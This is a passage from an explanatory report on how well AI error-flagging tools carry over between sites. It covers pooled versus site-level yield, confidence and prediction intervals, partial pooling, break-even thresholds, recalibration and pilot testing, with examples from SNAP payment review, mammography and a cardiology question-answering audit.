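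Simple scores with fixed rules became less accurate in the services where the measurements they rely on were less informative. Machine-learning models were more stable, probably because they can use other measurements when one stops being useful. But their results come from one institution, so they don't show that the models would be equally stable in another hospital.

### The best model on average

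A system that performs well on average at a new hospital can still be a poor choice for a large group of patients there. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on buyers choosing the model with the best average. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says this model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

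Olawale Salaudeen and his colleagues tested an assumption that researchers have generally made, that models rank the same by accuracy in a new setting, so the most accurate model at one hospital will also be the most accurate at the next. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and measured their accuracy there and in a second setting. Salaudeen's algorithm, OODSelect, then searched the second set of data for cases that the best models from the first setting tended to get wrong.

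Some of the chest X-ray models that performed best at one hospital were the worst models for up to 75 percent of patients at another. Their average accuracy at the second hospital was still high, which hid the failure. The researchers attribute the failure to misleading shortcuts, such as a marking that appears only on one hospital's X-rays.

OODSelect looks for cases where good models fail, so the 75 percent is the size of the largest such group it could find, not an estimate of how often a typical buyer would choose badly. The cases an algorithm groups together may also have nothing in common that a doctor could recognise. The researchers tried to set aside cases that are hard for every model, and they did find some recognisable groups. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with diseases of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest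 cavity.

Testing two error flaggers at the office that will use them is much better than relying on a national average. But the office's figure is also a pooled figure, so the product with the better overall result could still be the worse one for most of that office's cases, as happened with the film recommendation models.

### A simulation of food-assistance errors

No comparable field results exist for the SNAP tools described at the start, but Chohlas-Wood's simulation gives results for each state. The new federal cost-sharing rule applies from October 2027 to states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more. In the simulation, 26 states and the District of Columbia start at or above that level.

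The simulation compares three ways to choose what reviewers check. The first ranks whole cases by risk score, as before. The second uses a language model that reads the case file and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines the two, starting with flagged cases in order of risk and then moving on to unflagged cases.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 | If AI detects fewer kinds of error | If AI detects more kinds of error |
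|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 | 14 | 27 |
| Risk scores only | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Combined | 26 | 25 | 27 |

In the headline result, review with risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as combined review. This figure is the median of the cost ratios in the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reach the target, not a national saving, and in three of those jurisdictions combined review isn't cheaper. Reviewing AI flags alone can cost less than combined review in five states, including Nevada and Arizona, but in eight jurisdictions AI flags alone never reach the target, however many the staff review.

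Results differ widely between California and Massachusetts. In California, reviewers quickly bring the error rate below 6 percent with AI flags, but need about ten times as much staff time with risk scores. In Massachusetts, reviewers run out of useful flags while the rate is still above 6 percent, and the state would still face a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars. The AI can't find errors that leave no trace in the file, such as undisclosed income.

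All of these results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, because nobody has established how well AI can find SNAP errors. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors. With the earlier 80 percent correction rate, AI flags can remove at most about 64 percent of detectable errors. A state with a 9 percent error rate has to remove a third of its error dollars to reach 6 percent, so about 52 percent of those dollars would have to be detectable. A state that starts at 12 percent has to remove half, so about 78 percent would have to be detectable.

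The simulation also assumes that 80 percent of the flags are correct in every state and for every type of error, so states can differ in the errors they make but not in how well the AI works on their files. This seems optimistic, since a change of machine was enough to make a threshold unreliable for the Swiss mammograms. A state with poorly scanned documents or unusual benefit rules might get many more false flags than its neighbour.

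Two other choices make the target easier to reach in the simulation. It starts from public data that leave out ineligible households, which gives lower error rates than the official ones in nearly every jurisdiction. When it uses risk scores, it also picks the best set of checks for each state in hindsight. Some states that narrowly reach 6 percent in the simulation might therefore miss it in practice.

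Even with these advantages, the District of Columbia falls short, because it would have to eliminate about 57 percent of its error dollars and combined review eliminates only 55 percent. This is partly because reviewers who check a flag don't search the rest of that case for other errors. Chohlas-Wood recommends testing the AI against human assessments of real case files and then running pilots in the normal workflow. The pilots should also measure delays and requests for extra documents, because a state could meet its error target while making applicants wait longer for food.

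## How much evidence does a site figure need?

A site with a yield of about 20 percent has to check roughly 250 flags to measure that yield to within 5 percentage points. Measuring a capture of about 80 percent with the same precision takes roughly 250 errors, which at a base error rate of 5 percent means knowing the correct answer for about 5,000 cases. Few sites have that much evidence. In the Swiss mammography test, there were between 21 and 74 cancers per machine across the three machines.

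### Intervals for a small site

Suppose an office checks 100 flags and finds 20 errors. Its measured yield is 20 percent, but the next 100 flags from the same tool would probably give a slightly different number. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95 percent of repeated samples.

The textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the measured yield p from n flags and goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

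p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The Wald interval works badly when the sample is small or the proportion is close to 0 or 1. An office that found no errors in 20 flags would get an interval from 0 to 0, as if the true yield were known exactly. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of fewer than 50 observations. When the true proportion was high, the interval contained it less than 90 percent of the time in many settings, and 60 percent of the time or less in some. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

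The Wilson interval is more reliable. It consists of every true yield that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the true yield implies. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n)

| Errors found | Measured yield | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 flags | 0% | 0–16% |
| 4 in 20 flags | 20% | 8–42% |
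| 20 in 100 flags | 20% | 13–29% |
| 200 in 1,000 flags | 20% | 18–23% |

With 20 flags, the office can't tell whether reviews find an error 40 percent of the time or about 8 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many flags. By Anglin's calculations for a closely related interval, estimating a yield of 20 percent takes 61 flags for a margin of 10 points either way, 245 for 5 points and 983 for 2.5 points.

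Comparing two offices takes even more data. If the true yields are 20 and 30 percent, each office has to check about 290 flags for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Capture depends on the number of errors

For yield, n is the number of flags that people have checked. For capture, it is the number of errors, however many cases the site has. Anglin gives an example with 2,000 texts, of which 300 contain what a classifier is meant to detect. If the classifier finds 88 percent of these, the Wilson interval for its recall is 84 to 91 percent. With only 30 such texts, the interval would be 72 to 96 percent, and adding thousands of texts without it wouldn't narrow the interval.

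The CIViC check included only seven wrong entries, and the tool caught four of them, so the 95 percent Wilson interval for its capture rate runs from 25 to 84 percent.

This problem is worst for offices that make few errors. An office that gets 2 percent of its cases wrong has to determine the correct outcome of 1,000 cases to find 20 errors. If the tool flagged 12 of those, the true share of errors it catches could be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent.

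### Checking the cases nobody flagged

To measure capture, a site also has to check a random sample of its unflagged cases. If it checked only the cases customers complained about, it would probably overestimate the number of missed errors.

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases. The tool flags 100, of which 30 are errors. Reviewers also check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged cases and find 2 errors. Scaling up to all 900 gives an estimated 20 missed errors and a capture rate of 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. But the Wilson interval for 2 in 90 is 0.6 to 7.7 percent, or about 6 to 70 missed errors, so the capture rate could be anywhere from 30 to 85 percent.

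Finding no errors in the sample would still be consistent, at the 95 percent level, with an error rate of up to about 3.3 percent among the unflagged cases. At the upper limit, the tool would be missing about 30 errors, half of the total.

An office can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling suspicious cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling afterward. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did this in an audit of a system that answers questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions based on European guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines and flagged claims that the passages seemed to contradict. It flagged 606 claims over three runs with each of four search settings, and the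 audit confirmed 284 (47 percent) as errors.

To find out what the checker had missed, the researchers took a sample of 300 claims it had accepted and had GPT-5.4 check them again. GPT-5.4 disputed 11. A practising doctor then judged all 11, plus 89 drawn at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict:

| | Claims in sample | Claims the doctor judged | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
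| GPT-5.4 agreed with acceptance | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 disputed acceptance | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |

The doctor found 5 errors in 100 claims, but 5 percent is too high an estimate for accepted claims in general. Disputed claims were 11 percent of those the doctor judged and only 3.7 percent of the sample they came from. Weighting each group by its share of the sample gives:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%

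(Masimov and colleagues say that simple pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but 5 percent is only about 1.6 times 3.2 percent.)

The published 95 percent interval is 0.7 to 6.7 percent. It's wide mainly because each of the 89 randomly chosen claims stands for more than three others. One more error among them would have raised the estimate to 4.2 percent, compared with only 3.5 percent for one more error among the disputed claims.

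A small error rate among accepted claims can still mean many missed errors. The system accepted 14,274 claims, and Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 of them were wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. If the accepted claims all come from the same first round of checking as the 606 flags, the checker caught 284 of about 736 errors, or 39 percent, with a range of 23 to 75 percent.

The paper's own recall figures are harder to interpret. A single run caught 36 to 41 percent of the known errors. All the settings and runs together caught 100 percent by construction, because the audit could identify an error only if at least one run had flagged it.

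### A hundred flags from five caseworkers

These intervals all assume that the cases are independent, but often they aren't. One caseworker may keep making the same mistake, or one patient may have several scans that are all hard to read. Another flag from the same person then adds less information than a flag from somebody new.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each person contributes m flags, and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between people, then:

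- design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)
- effective number of flags = actual number / design effect

Suppose an office's 100 flags come from five caseworkers with 20 flags each, and ρ is 0.1, about the value in Anglin's simulations. The design effect is 2.9, so the 100 flags provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

Five people are also too few to estimate reliably how much people differ. A further correction multiplies the effective number of flags by (1.96 / t)², where t is the corresponding value from the t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are people. For five people, t is 2.78, which reduces the effective number from 34 to 17. If 20 of the 100 flags marked real errors, the interval for the yield is 8 to 43 percent, about as wide as for 20 independent flags.

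Anglin found that both corrections matter. In a simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, one type of interval contained the true value 93.0 percent of the time with only the design-effect correction and 94.7 percent of the time with both corrections.

In the cardiology audit, the same claim was often flagged under several settings and in several runs, so the 606 flags concerned only 160 distinct claims. Of these claims, 59 (37 percent) were errors, compared with 47 percent when every flag is counted separately. The per-flag figure is higher because real errors tended to be flagged more often. Claims flagged under all four settings were errors 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those flagged under only one.

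When one person makes all the judgments, the figures can't be corrected for that person's bias. Masimov and colleagues acknowledge that the same doctor confirmed the errors and judged the accepted claims in the cardiology audit. If that doctor is stricter than most, every figure shifts, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect this. Having a second doctor judge even some of the same claims would show roughly how large the problem is.

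### Borrowing information from other sites

A small site can get a better estimate by using results from other sites. Ignoring them gives the noisy figures above, while applying the pooled yield everywhere ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that depends on how much data each site has. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Convert each site's yield to log-odds, ln(yield / (1 − yield)). A yield of 30 percent becomes −0.85. Log-odds can take any value, so the model can't predict a yield below 0 or above 100 percent.
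2. Work out the sampling variance of each site's log-odds, which is roughly 1 / errors found + 1 / flags that were not errors.
3. Assume that the true log-odds of the sites follow a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and estimate both from all the sites.
4. Give the site's own result a weight of τ² / (τ² + sampling variance), and give μ the rest.
5. Convert the weighted average back to a yield.

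Here are the results for three offices with the same measured yield, if the mean yield is 30 percent and τ is 0.5:

| Errors found | Measured yield | Weight on own result | Partially pooled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 20 flags | 20% | 44% | 25% |
| 20 in 100 flags | 20% | 80% | 22% |
| 200 in 1,000 flags | 20% | 98% | 20% |

The smallest office moves halfway toward the mean because 4 errors in 20 flags is weak evidence that it differs from the others. The largest hardly moves. (The formula for the sampling variance fails when a site has found no errors, so statisticians usually fit the model directly to the counts.)

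Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a site where the tool fails. If an office finds 1 error in 20 flags, a model fitted to the counts puts its yield at about 18 percent, because it attributes most of the office's shortfall from the average to chance. If the true yield is 5 percent, the same as the raw figure, the adjusted estimate is more than three times the true yield.

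*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) states that replacing a site's estimate entirely with the centre lowers the expected squared error only if the squared distance between the site's true value and the centre is less than the sampling variance. For the office with 4 errors in 20 flags, the true yield would have to be between roughly 20 and 43 percent. The milder adjustment in the table helps over a wider range, from about 15 to 51 percent. Nobody knows beforehand whether a site's true yield lies in that range, so a manager should see the raw counts next to the adjusted figure.

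The centre should also suit the site. A hospital with an unusual X-ray machine has more in common with other hospitals that use that machine than with the average of all hospitals, and the model can include features such as machine type.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to AUROC and other measures. Its method models the distribution of scores separately for people with and without the condition, and shares information between similar groups. An estimate for men aged 39 to 52 of one ethnicity can then draw on data from men of the same age from another. In tests on heart disease risk and hospital readmissions, where the researchers knew or could calculate the true figures, this gave more accurate estimates for small groups than using each group's data alone. The paper also recommends checking the model's fit on data it hasn't seen, and going back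 to the plain subgroup figures if a simple curve fitted separately to each group predicts new scores better.

### The average site and the next site

A manager whose office has never used the tool has no local data. A developer might offer the average yield at other sites, with a confidence interval. Studying more sites narrows that interval but doesn't reduce the differences between sites.

The manager needs a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true yield at a new site. If the mean yield is 30 percent, τ is 0.5 and the error in the mean is negligible, the interval runs from −0.85 − 1.96 × 0.5 to −0.85 + 1.96 × 0.5 in log-odds, or about 14 to 53 percent. About one new site in seven would have a yield below 20 percent.

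In practice both the mean and τ are estimates. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, describe the formula that researchers commonly use when they combine K studies:

estimated mean ± t × √(squared standard error of the mean + estimated τ²)

Here t comes from the t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. The next table applies this to sites with an estimated mean of 30 percent and an estimated τ of 0.5, assuming that each site has so many flags that its own yield is practically certain:

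| Sites studied | Confidence interval for the mean yield | Prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19–44% | 7–71% |
| 10 | 23–38% | 11–59% |
| 20 | 25–35% | 13–56% |
| 100 | 28–32% | 14–54% |

A developer with data from 100 sites could truthfully advertise an average yield of "30 percent, plus or minus 2", and the yield at a buyer's own site could still be 15 or 50 percent.

Even the intervals in the right-hand column are often too narrow when there are few sites, because the formula treats the estimate of τ as exact. With five sites, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 1.4. If τ is 0.3, 95 percent of new sites would have yields between 19 and 44 percent. If it is 1.4, the range would be 2 to 88 percent. When the five sites happen to have similar yields, the estimated τ can be close to zero, and the prediction interval will be far too narrow.

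In Noma and Schwarzer's simulations of 4 to 20 studies, the standard intervals contained the true value for a new study much less than 95 percent of the time when there were few studies, especially with five. Their method draws a plausible τ from the range the data support, then a plausible mean, and then a new study. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95 percent of the simulated studies as the interval. These intervals were generally somewhat wider than those of other methods, and they contained the true value about 95 percent of the time or slightly more. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, also report that intervals typically reach the intended 95 percent with more than three studies if they allow for the uncertainty in τ, and typically fall short if they don't.

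A few sites can be enough if the effect is large compared with the differences between sites. Noma and Schwarzer reanalysed data on two medical questions, with six studies each. Intravenous iron helped heart failure patients on average, but every prediction interval included the possibility of no benefit in a new study. For drugs that prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, every method predicted a benefit in a new study too.

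Performance can also be very similar across sites. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, recommend internal-external cross-validation, in which researchers build a model on all sites except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each site. They cite a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, built with data on 74,944 people in nine UK regions. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. A developer with data from many sites could measure yield the same way and publish the spread, because sites with equal AUROCs can have very different yields.

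A prediction interval applies only to sites comparable to those in the study. If every study site used the same brand of scanner, the interval doesn't apply to a hospital that uses a different brand. The interval also describes the new site's true yield, so the yield measured from its first few flags can easily fall outside it. With 20 flags, the range for the measured yield is about 10 to 63 percent, compared with 14 to 53 percent for the true yield.

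### Chance findings among many sites

Critics of site and subgroup reporting reasonably object that anyone who looks at enough results will find something alarming. Suppose a company has 50 offices, all with a true yield of 30 percent, and each checks 20 flags. Chance alone will usually give at least one office a yield of 10 percent or less and at least one a yield of 50 percent or more. If the company calculates a 95 percent interval for each office, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one interval will miss the true yield.

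Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, agree that finding some disparity is unsurprising when an audit covers many groups and several measures. They see this as a reason to use better statistics, because a model can treat a few broad groups equally and still do badly for smaller groups within them.

Naming the groups before looking at the results stops analysts from picking whichever split looks most dramatic. This is easy with sites because the list of offices exists before anyone tests the tool. But it doesn't make the figures for small groups more precise. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) discusses clinical trials with 10 to 30 subgroups chosen beforehand, and notes that people still tend to read too much into the most extreme results. It recommends a form of partial pooling,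 which pulls results toward the overall average and moves extreme results from small groups the most.

Analysts can also widen the intervals. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a wrong interval by the number of groups. With 50 offices, 5 percent becomes 0.1 percent, so each office gets a 99.9 percent interval instead of a 95 percent one. An office with 20 errors in 100 flags then has an interval of 10 to 36 percent instead of 13 to 29. The chance that at least one of the 50 intervals is wrong is then at most about 5 percent.

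This is very cautious if the aim is only to decide which offices deserve a closer look. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the offices it picks out. It sorts the offices by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the office were no different from the rest. With 50 offices and a limit of 10 percent, it compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.002, the next with 0.004, the next with 0.006 and so on. It then finds the last office whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and picks out that office and all those before it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure to find groups for which a model performs differently.

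Cherian and Candès use both kinds of guarantee. To certify that a model works well enough for every group, they calculate bounds that all hold at once with 95 percent confidence. To flag groups with problems, they limit only the share of flagged groups that are false alarms, because wrongly certifying a group does more harm than investigating it unnecessarily. One of their audits covered COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups in which people who didn't reoffend were labelled high-risk at a rate at least 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false alarms to 10 percent.

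Stricter statistics make it easier to miss real problems, especially at small sites. Suppose the usual yield is 30 percent and one office's true yield is 15 percent. With 20 flags, there is an 18 percent chance that the office's ordinary 95 percent interval will exclude 30 percent. With 100 flags, the chance is about 96 percent. Correcting for 50 offices would lower both figures. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on synthetic data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that an audit's output can look the same whether there is no disparity or the subgroup was too small to reveal one. Anyone reporting "no significant differences between sites" should therefore state how large a difference the analysis could have detected.

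Lists of groups drawn up in advance can also leave out a group for which the system performs differently. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) propose an algorithm that searches for such groups. It finds the characteristic most strongly linked to gaps between predicted and actual outcomes, splits the patients where the gap is most pronounced, and repeats the search within each part. It stops when no characteristic passes a significance test corrected for the number of characteristics tested.

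In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the algorithm wrongly made a split 4.8 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent. When the differences were large, it made at least one split 94 percent of the time. These simulations covered only errors in predicted risk, so they don't show how well the algorithm works for yield.

Neher and Wolfson then applied the algorithm to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from an international trial. They built the models on 20 percent of the data, searched for groups in 60 percent and checked the findings on the remaining 20 percent. One model underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no history of cardiovascular disease. It overestimated the risk for a group of 5,993 American patients without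 certain signs of a severe heart attack. Many of the patterns reappeared in the held-out data, and they were more stable when the researchers ignored groups of fewer than 50 patients.

They still describe the estimates from the search as exploratory. A search picks out groups because their results are extreme, so part of the gap is usually luck, and the gap tends to shrink in new data. If an agency finds a very low yield for self-employed applicants at three offices, it should measure the tool's yield for that group again on the next few months' cases before changing anything.

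## Can one pooled figure at a fixed review budget justify deployment at each site?

One pooled figure usually can't justify deployment at each site, because a pooled yield carries over only if four things at the site are similar to those in the pooled data: the base error rate, the scores the detector gives to errors and to correct cases, the rule for choosing which cases to review, and the reviewers' ability to confirm and correct errors. A difference in any of these can change the yield even if the detector stays the same.

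### What has to carry over

Suppose a detector flags every case above a fixed threshold. It flags a share s of the errors (its capture) and a share f of the correct cases. Then:

yield = (base error rate × s) / (base error rate × s + (1 − base error rate) × f)

If a site has 1,000 cases and 10 percent are wrong, a detector that flags 60 percent of the errors (s) and 5 percent of the correct cases (f) will flag 60 errors and 45 correct cases, so the yield is 57 percent. The table changes one condition at a time. The row with 200 reviews assumes bell-curve scores, as in earlier examples.

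| Difference at the new site | Errors flagged | Correct cases flagged | Measured yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Only 2% of cases are wrong | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Errors are harder to spot, so s is 40% | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Unfamiliar forms raise the scores of correct cases, so f is 15% | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Reviewers check the 200 most suspicious cases | 79 | 121 | 39% |
| Reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors they see | 60 | 45 | 34% |

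The base error rate can also change at a site that already uses the tool. If better training cuts an office's error rate from 10 to 2 percent, a manager who watches only the yield might think the detector has broken.

In their guide to evaluating clinical prediction models, Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods because care, patients and local definitions of the outcome differ. They say that nobody can prove that a model is always valid, and that a model should be validated in each setting where it is meant to be used.

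### Three sites with the same detector

Whether a yield is high enough depends on what a review costs and what finding an error is worth:

break-even yield = cost of a review / value of finding an error

If a review costs $50 and finding an error is worth $200, the break-even yield is 25 percent. Here is the same detector at three sites with 1,000 cases each, where it again catches 60 percent of errors and flags 5 percent of correct cases:

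| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 2% | 10% | 20% | 10.7% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 6.1% | 10.5% | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| Errors found / reviews | 12 / 61 | 60 / 105 | 120 / 160 | 192 / 326 |
| Yield | 20% | 57% | 75% | 59% |
| Lift | 9.8 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Value of errors found minus cost of reviews | −$650 | $6,750 | $16,000 | $22,100 |

The pooled yield of 59 percent is more than twice the break-even yield of 25 percent, but site 1 loses money. If there were 34 sites like it alongside sites 2 and 3, the pooled yield would still be just above break-even, although 34 of the 36 sites would be losing money.

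The base error rate at which a site breaks even follows from the formula for yield. In odds (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error), it is:

break-even odds of an error = (f / s) × break-even yield / (1 − break-even yield)

In the example, this gives odds of (5/60) × (25/75) = 1/36, or a base error rate of 2.7 percent. A site with a lower rate shouldn't use the detector at this threshold.

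The break-even yield can also differ between sites. If reviewers correct only 80 percent of the errors they find, and finding an error is worth nothing unless it is corrected, then finding an error is worth $160 on average and the break-even yield rises to 31 percent. Site 1 might also have salaried reviewers who currently check random cases and have nothing more useful to do. Their reviews have a yield of 2 percent, so the detector would make them almost ten times as productive at no extra cost. Site 1 has the highest lift of the three sites, even though it is the only one that fails the break-even test.

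### Local thresholds and recalibration

Site 1 loses money partly because the threshold is wrong for that site. The next table compares three ways of choosing cases, assuming that scores follow bell curves and that AUROC is 0.91 at every site. The numbers are rounded.

| | Same threshold everywhere | Each site reviews 10% of its cases | Each site reviews cases with a risk of 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
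| Site 1 | 12 errors in 61 reviews (20%) | 14 in 100 (14%) | 6 in 14 (44%) |
| Site 2 | 60 in 105 (57%) | 58 in 100 (58%) | 64 in 121 (53%) |
| Site 3 | 120 in 160 (75%) | 85 in 100 (85%) | 157 in 266 (59%) |
| All | 192 in 326 (59%) | 158 in 300 (53%) | 228 in 401 (57%) |
| Total value minus cost | $22,100 | $16,600 | $25,500 |

When every site reviews 10 percent of its cases, site 1 has to lower its threshold to find enough cases, so its yield drops to 14 percent. Site 3 has to raise its threshold and leaves many likely errors unreviewed. Equal budgets make the workload predictable, but they make the yields less equal and reduce the total value.

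In the last column, each site stops reviewing when another review would cost more than it is worth on average. Site 1 then does only 14 reviews, for a net gain of about $520. The pooled yield is slightly lower than with the same threshold everywhere, but the total value is about 15 percent higher, so a buyer who compared these two plans by pooled yield would choose the worse one.

To use a cut-off of 25 percent risk, a site needs scores that are accurate probabilities there. Recalibration adjusts the scores to make them so. If only the base error rate differs from that of the developer's sites, the adjustment is simple:

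new odds = old odds × (odds of an error at this site / odds of an error at the developer's sites)

Suppose 10 percent of cases were wrong at the developer's sites, and the detector gives a case a 50 percent chance of being an error. The correct probability is about 16 percent at a site where 2 percent of cases are wrong, and 69 percent at a site where 20 percent are wrong.

Collins and colleagues describe a test in which the Framingham heart disease score overestimated risk for men of all ages. Acting on the score at the treatment thresholds then in use brought no net benefit, and the test showed that different thresholds were necessary. They also describe a method for updating outdated models. It keeps the predictor effects estimated from all the data and re-estimates only the overall level of risk from the most recent period. A small site could do something similar, since it can estimate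 one number much more reliably than a whole new model.

Recalibration does little for a site with a local review budget. If it changes scores but not their order, the site reviews the same cases, so yield and capture stay the same. Recalibration helps when there is a fixed threshold, or when sites share a review queue and one site's scores are too high or too low.

A separate cut-off can't help a detector distinguish errors from correct cases that get the same score, find errors that the file shows no sign of, or make reviewers better at their job. In the Swiss mammography test, a separate cut-off for the Philips machine reduced missed cancers but didn't eliminate them.

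A site also needs local evidence to recalibrate. If site 1 fully checked 200 random cases and found 4 errors, the 95 percent interval for its base error rate would run from 0.8 to 5.0 percent. The break-even rate of 2.7 percent is well inside that range, so its staff still wouldn't know whether the original threshold was worth using.

### When a pooled figure is good enough

The case for relying on a pooled figure is much stronger if one organisation pays for all the reviews and can send its reviewers anywhere. In the three-site example, such an organisation gains $22,100. But it would gain $650 more by ignoring site 1's flags, and about $1,170 more by raising the threshold there. The pooled figure therefore justifies the programme as a whole, but not the same threshold at every site. It also applies only to the current mix of sites, so an organisation that expands into offices with fewer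 errors should expect a lower yield.

Even an organisation that cares only about the total number of errors found would gain from looking at each site. With the same threshold everywhere, the least suspicious case that site 1 reviews has about a 7 percent chance of being an error, while the cases just below the threshold at site 3 have about a 48 percent chance. Moving reviews from site 1 to site 3 would find more errors with the same number of reviews.

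A pooled figure is also more convincing if results have varied little between many sites. The buyer should check that yield varied little under the review rule the new site will use, and not just AUROC, which is the same at all three sites in the example. The published results may also come from unusually successful sites. Collins and colleagues believe that publication bias is "most certainly a concern" in tests of prediction models at new sites, because researchers generally publish only favourable ones. If the studied sites are a fair selection and include sites like the buyer's, a prediction interval for yield that lies entirely above break-even is a good reason to start using the tool without a long local trial.

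The hardest case is a site too small to test alone. A test needs about 560 flags to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a yield of 20 percent is below a break-even yield of 25 percent. An office with 300 cases a year and the same error rate as site 1 would get about 18 flags a year, so the test would take about 30 years. The office has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. It can take the capture of 60 percent and the false flag rate of 5 percent from that evidence and combine them with its own base error rate of 2 percent. The formula then gives a yield of 20 percent, so the pooled yield of 59 percent is the wrong figure for this office to use.

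This estimate still assumes that the system scores errors and correct cases at the small office much as it does at the larger sites, so the borrowed figures should come from offices that use the same forms and rules. The small office can estimate its base error rate from past audits.

### Testing the tool at the site first

A site with enough cases can begin with a silent trial, in which the tool scores live cases for several weeks but nobody acts on the scores. This shows how many flags reviewers would get and whether the scores look like those at the developer's sites. The silent trial in London took only about two weeks to show that the mammography system's thresholds were too low.

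The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) has shown interest in this kind of evidence. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper describes several ways to confirm that a device works in realistic conditions, ranging from tests on old patient data, through "shadow deployment", to a full prospective study. The discussion paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the FDA to any approach.

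A silent trial can't show how reviewers would respond to flags, so the next step is a pilot in which they check some. The site should mix the flagged cases with randomly chosen ones and not tell reviewers which are which. If an office can do 100 reviews a week and gives 20 of them to random cases, after ten weeks it will have results for 800 flagged cases and 200 random ones. It can then calculate the yield from the flagged cases, estimate the base error rate from the random ones, and use both to estimate the lift.

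If 20 percent of flagged cases and 2 percent of random cases contain errors, including random reviews means the office finds three or four fewer errors a week than it would by reviewing only flagged cases. The office also needs to compare the tool with its current way of choosing cases. If 15 percent of the cases that experienced supervisors already pick contain errors, the tool raises that rate by only 5 percentage points.

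The site should decide in advance when to stop the pilot. A manager who checks the results every day and stops at the first good week will often adopt a tool that doesn't work. One solution is a sequential test, which allows a decision after every flag. Suppose the break-even yield is 25 percent, and the office wants to adopt a tool with a yield of 30 percent and reject one with a yield of 20 percent. It can proceed as follows:

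1. Start a running score at zero.
2. Add 0.405 for each flag that proves to be an error, and subtract 0.134 for each one that doesn't. (These numbers are the natural logarithms of 30/20 and 70/80.)
3. Adopt the tool if the score reaches 2.94, and reject it if the score reaches −2.94.

If the flags are independent, the chance of a wrong decision is at most about 5 percent for a tool with either of those yields. The test needs about 100 flags on average, compared with about 200 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. If none of the first 23 flags is an error, the office can stop there. The test takes longest when the true yield is close to 25 percent, but then the decision makes little difference.

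### Paying for the test out of the review budget

*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) proposes a method that uses part of the normal review budget to test whether a new ranking would be better than an office's existing review queue. Tao and Jiang developed it for software that detects network attacks. Such software can be very confident that a new type of attack is harmless, so a queue that starts with its least confident decisions will miss many of these mistakes.

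PairAudit's new ranking uses the detector's classifications of a device or connection and of its neighbours in the network. It learns which combinations are normal and gives priority to surprising ones. A shared server can have many infected neighbours without being infected itself, so the ranking considers the features of the device or connection itself before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

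The new ranking doesn't replace the old queue straight away. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, the procedure works like this:

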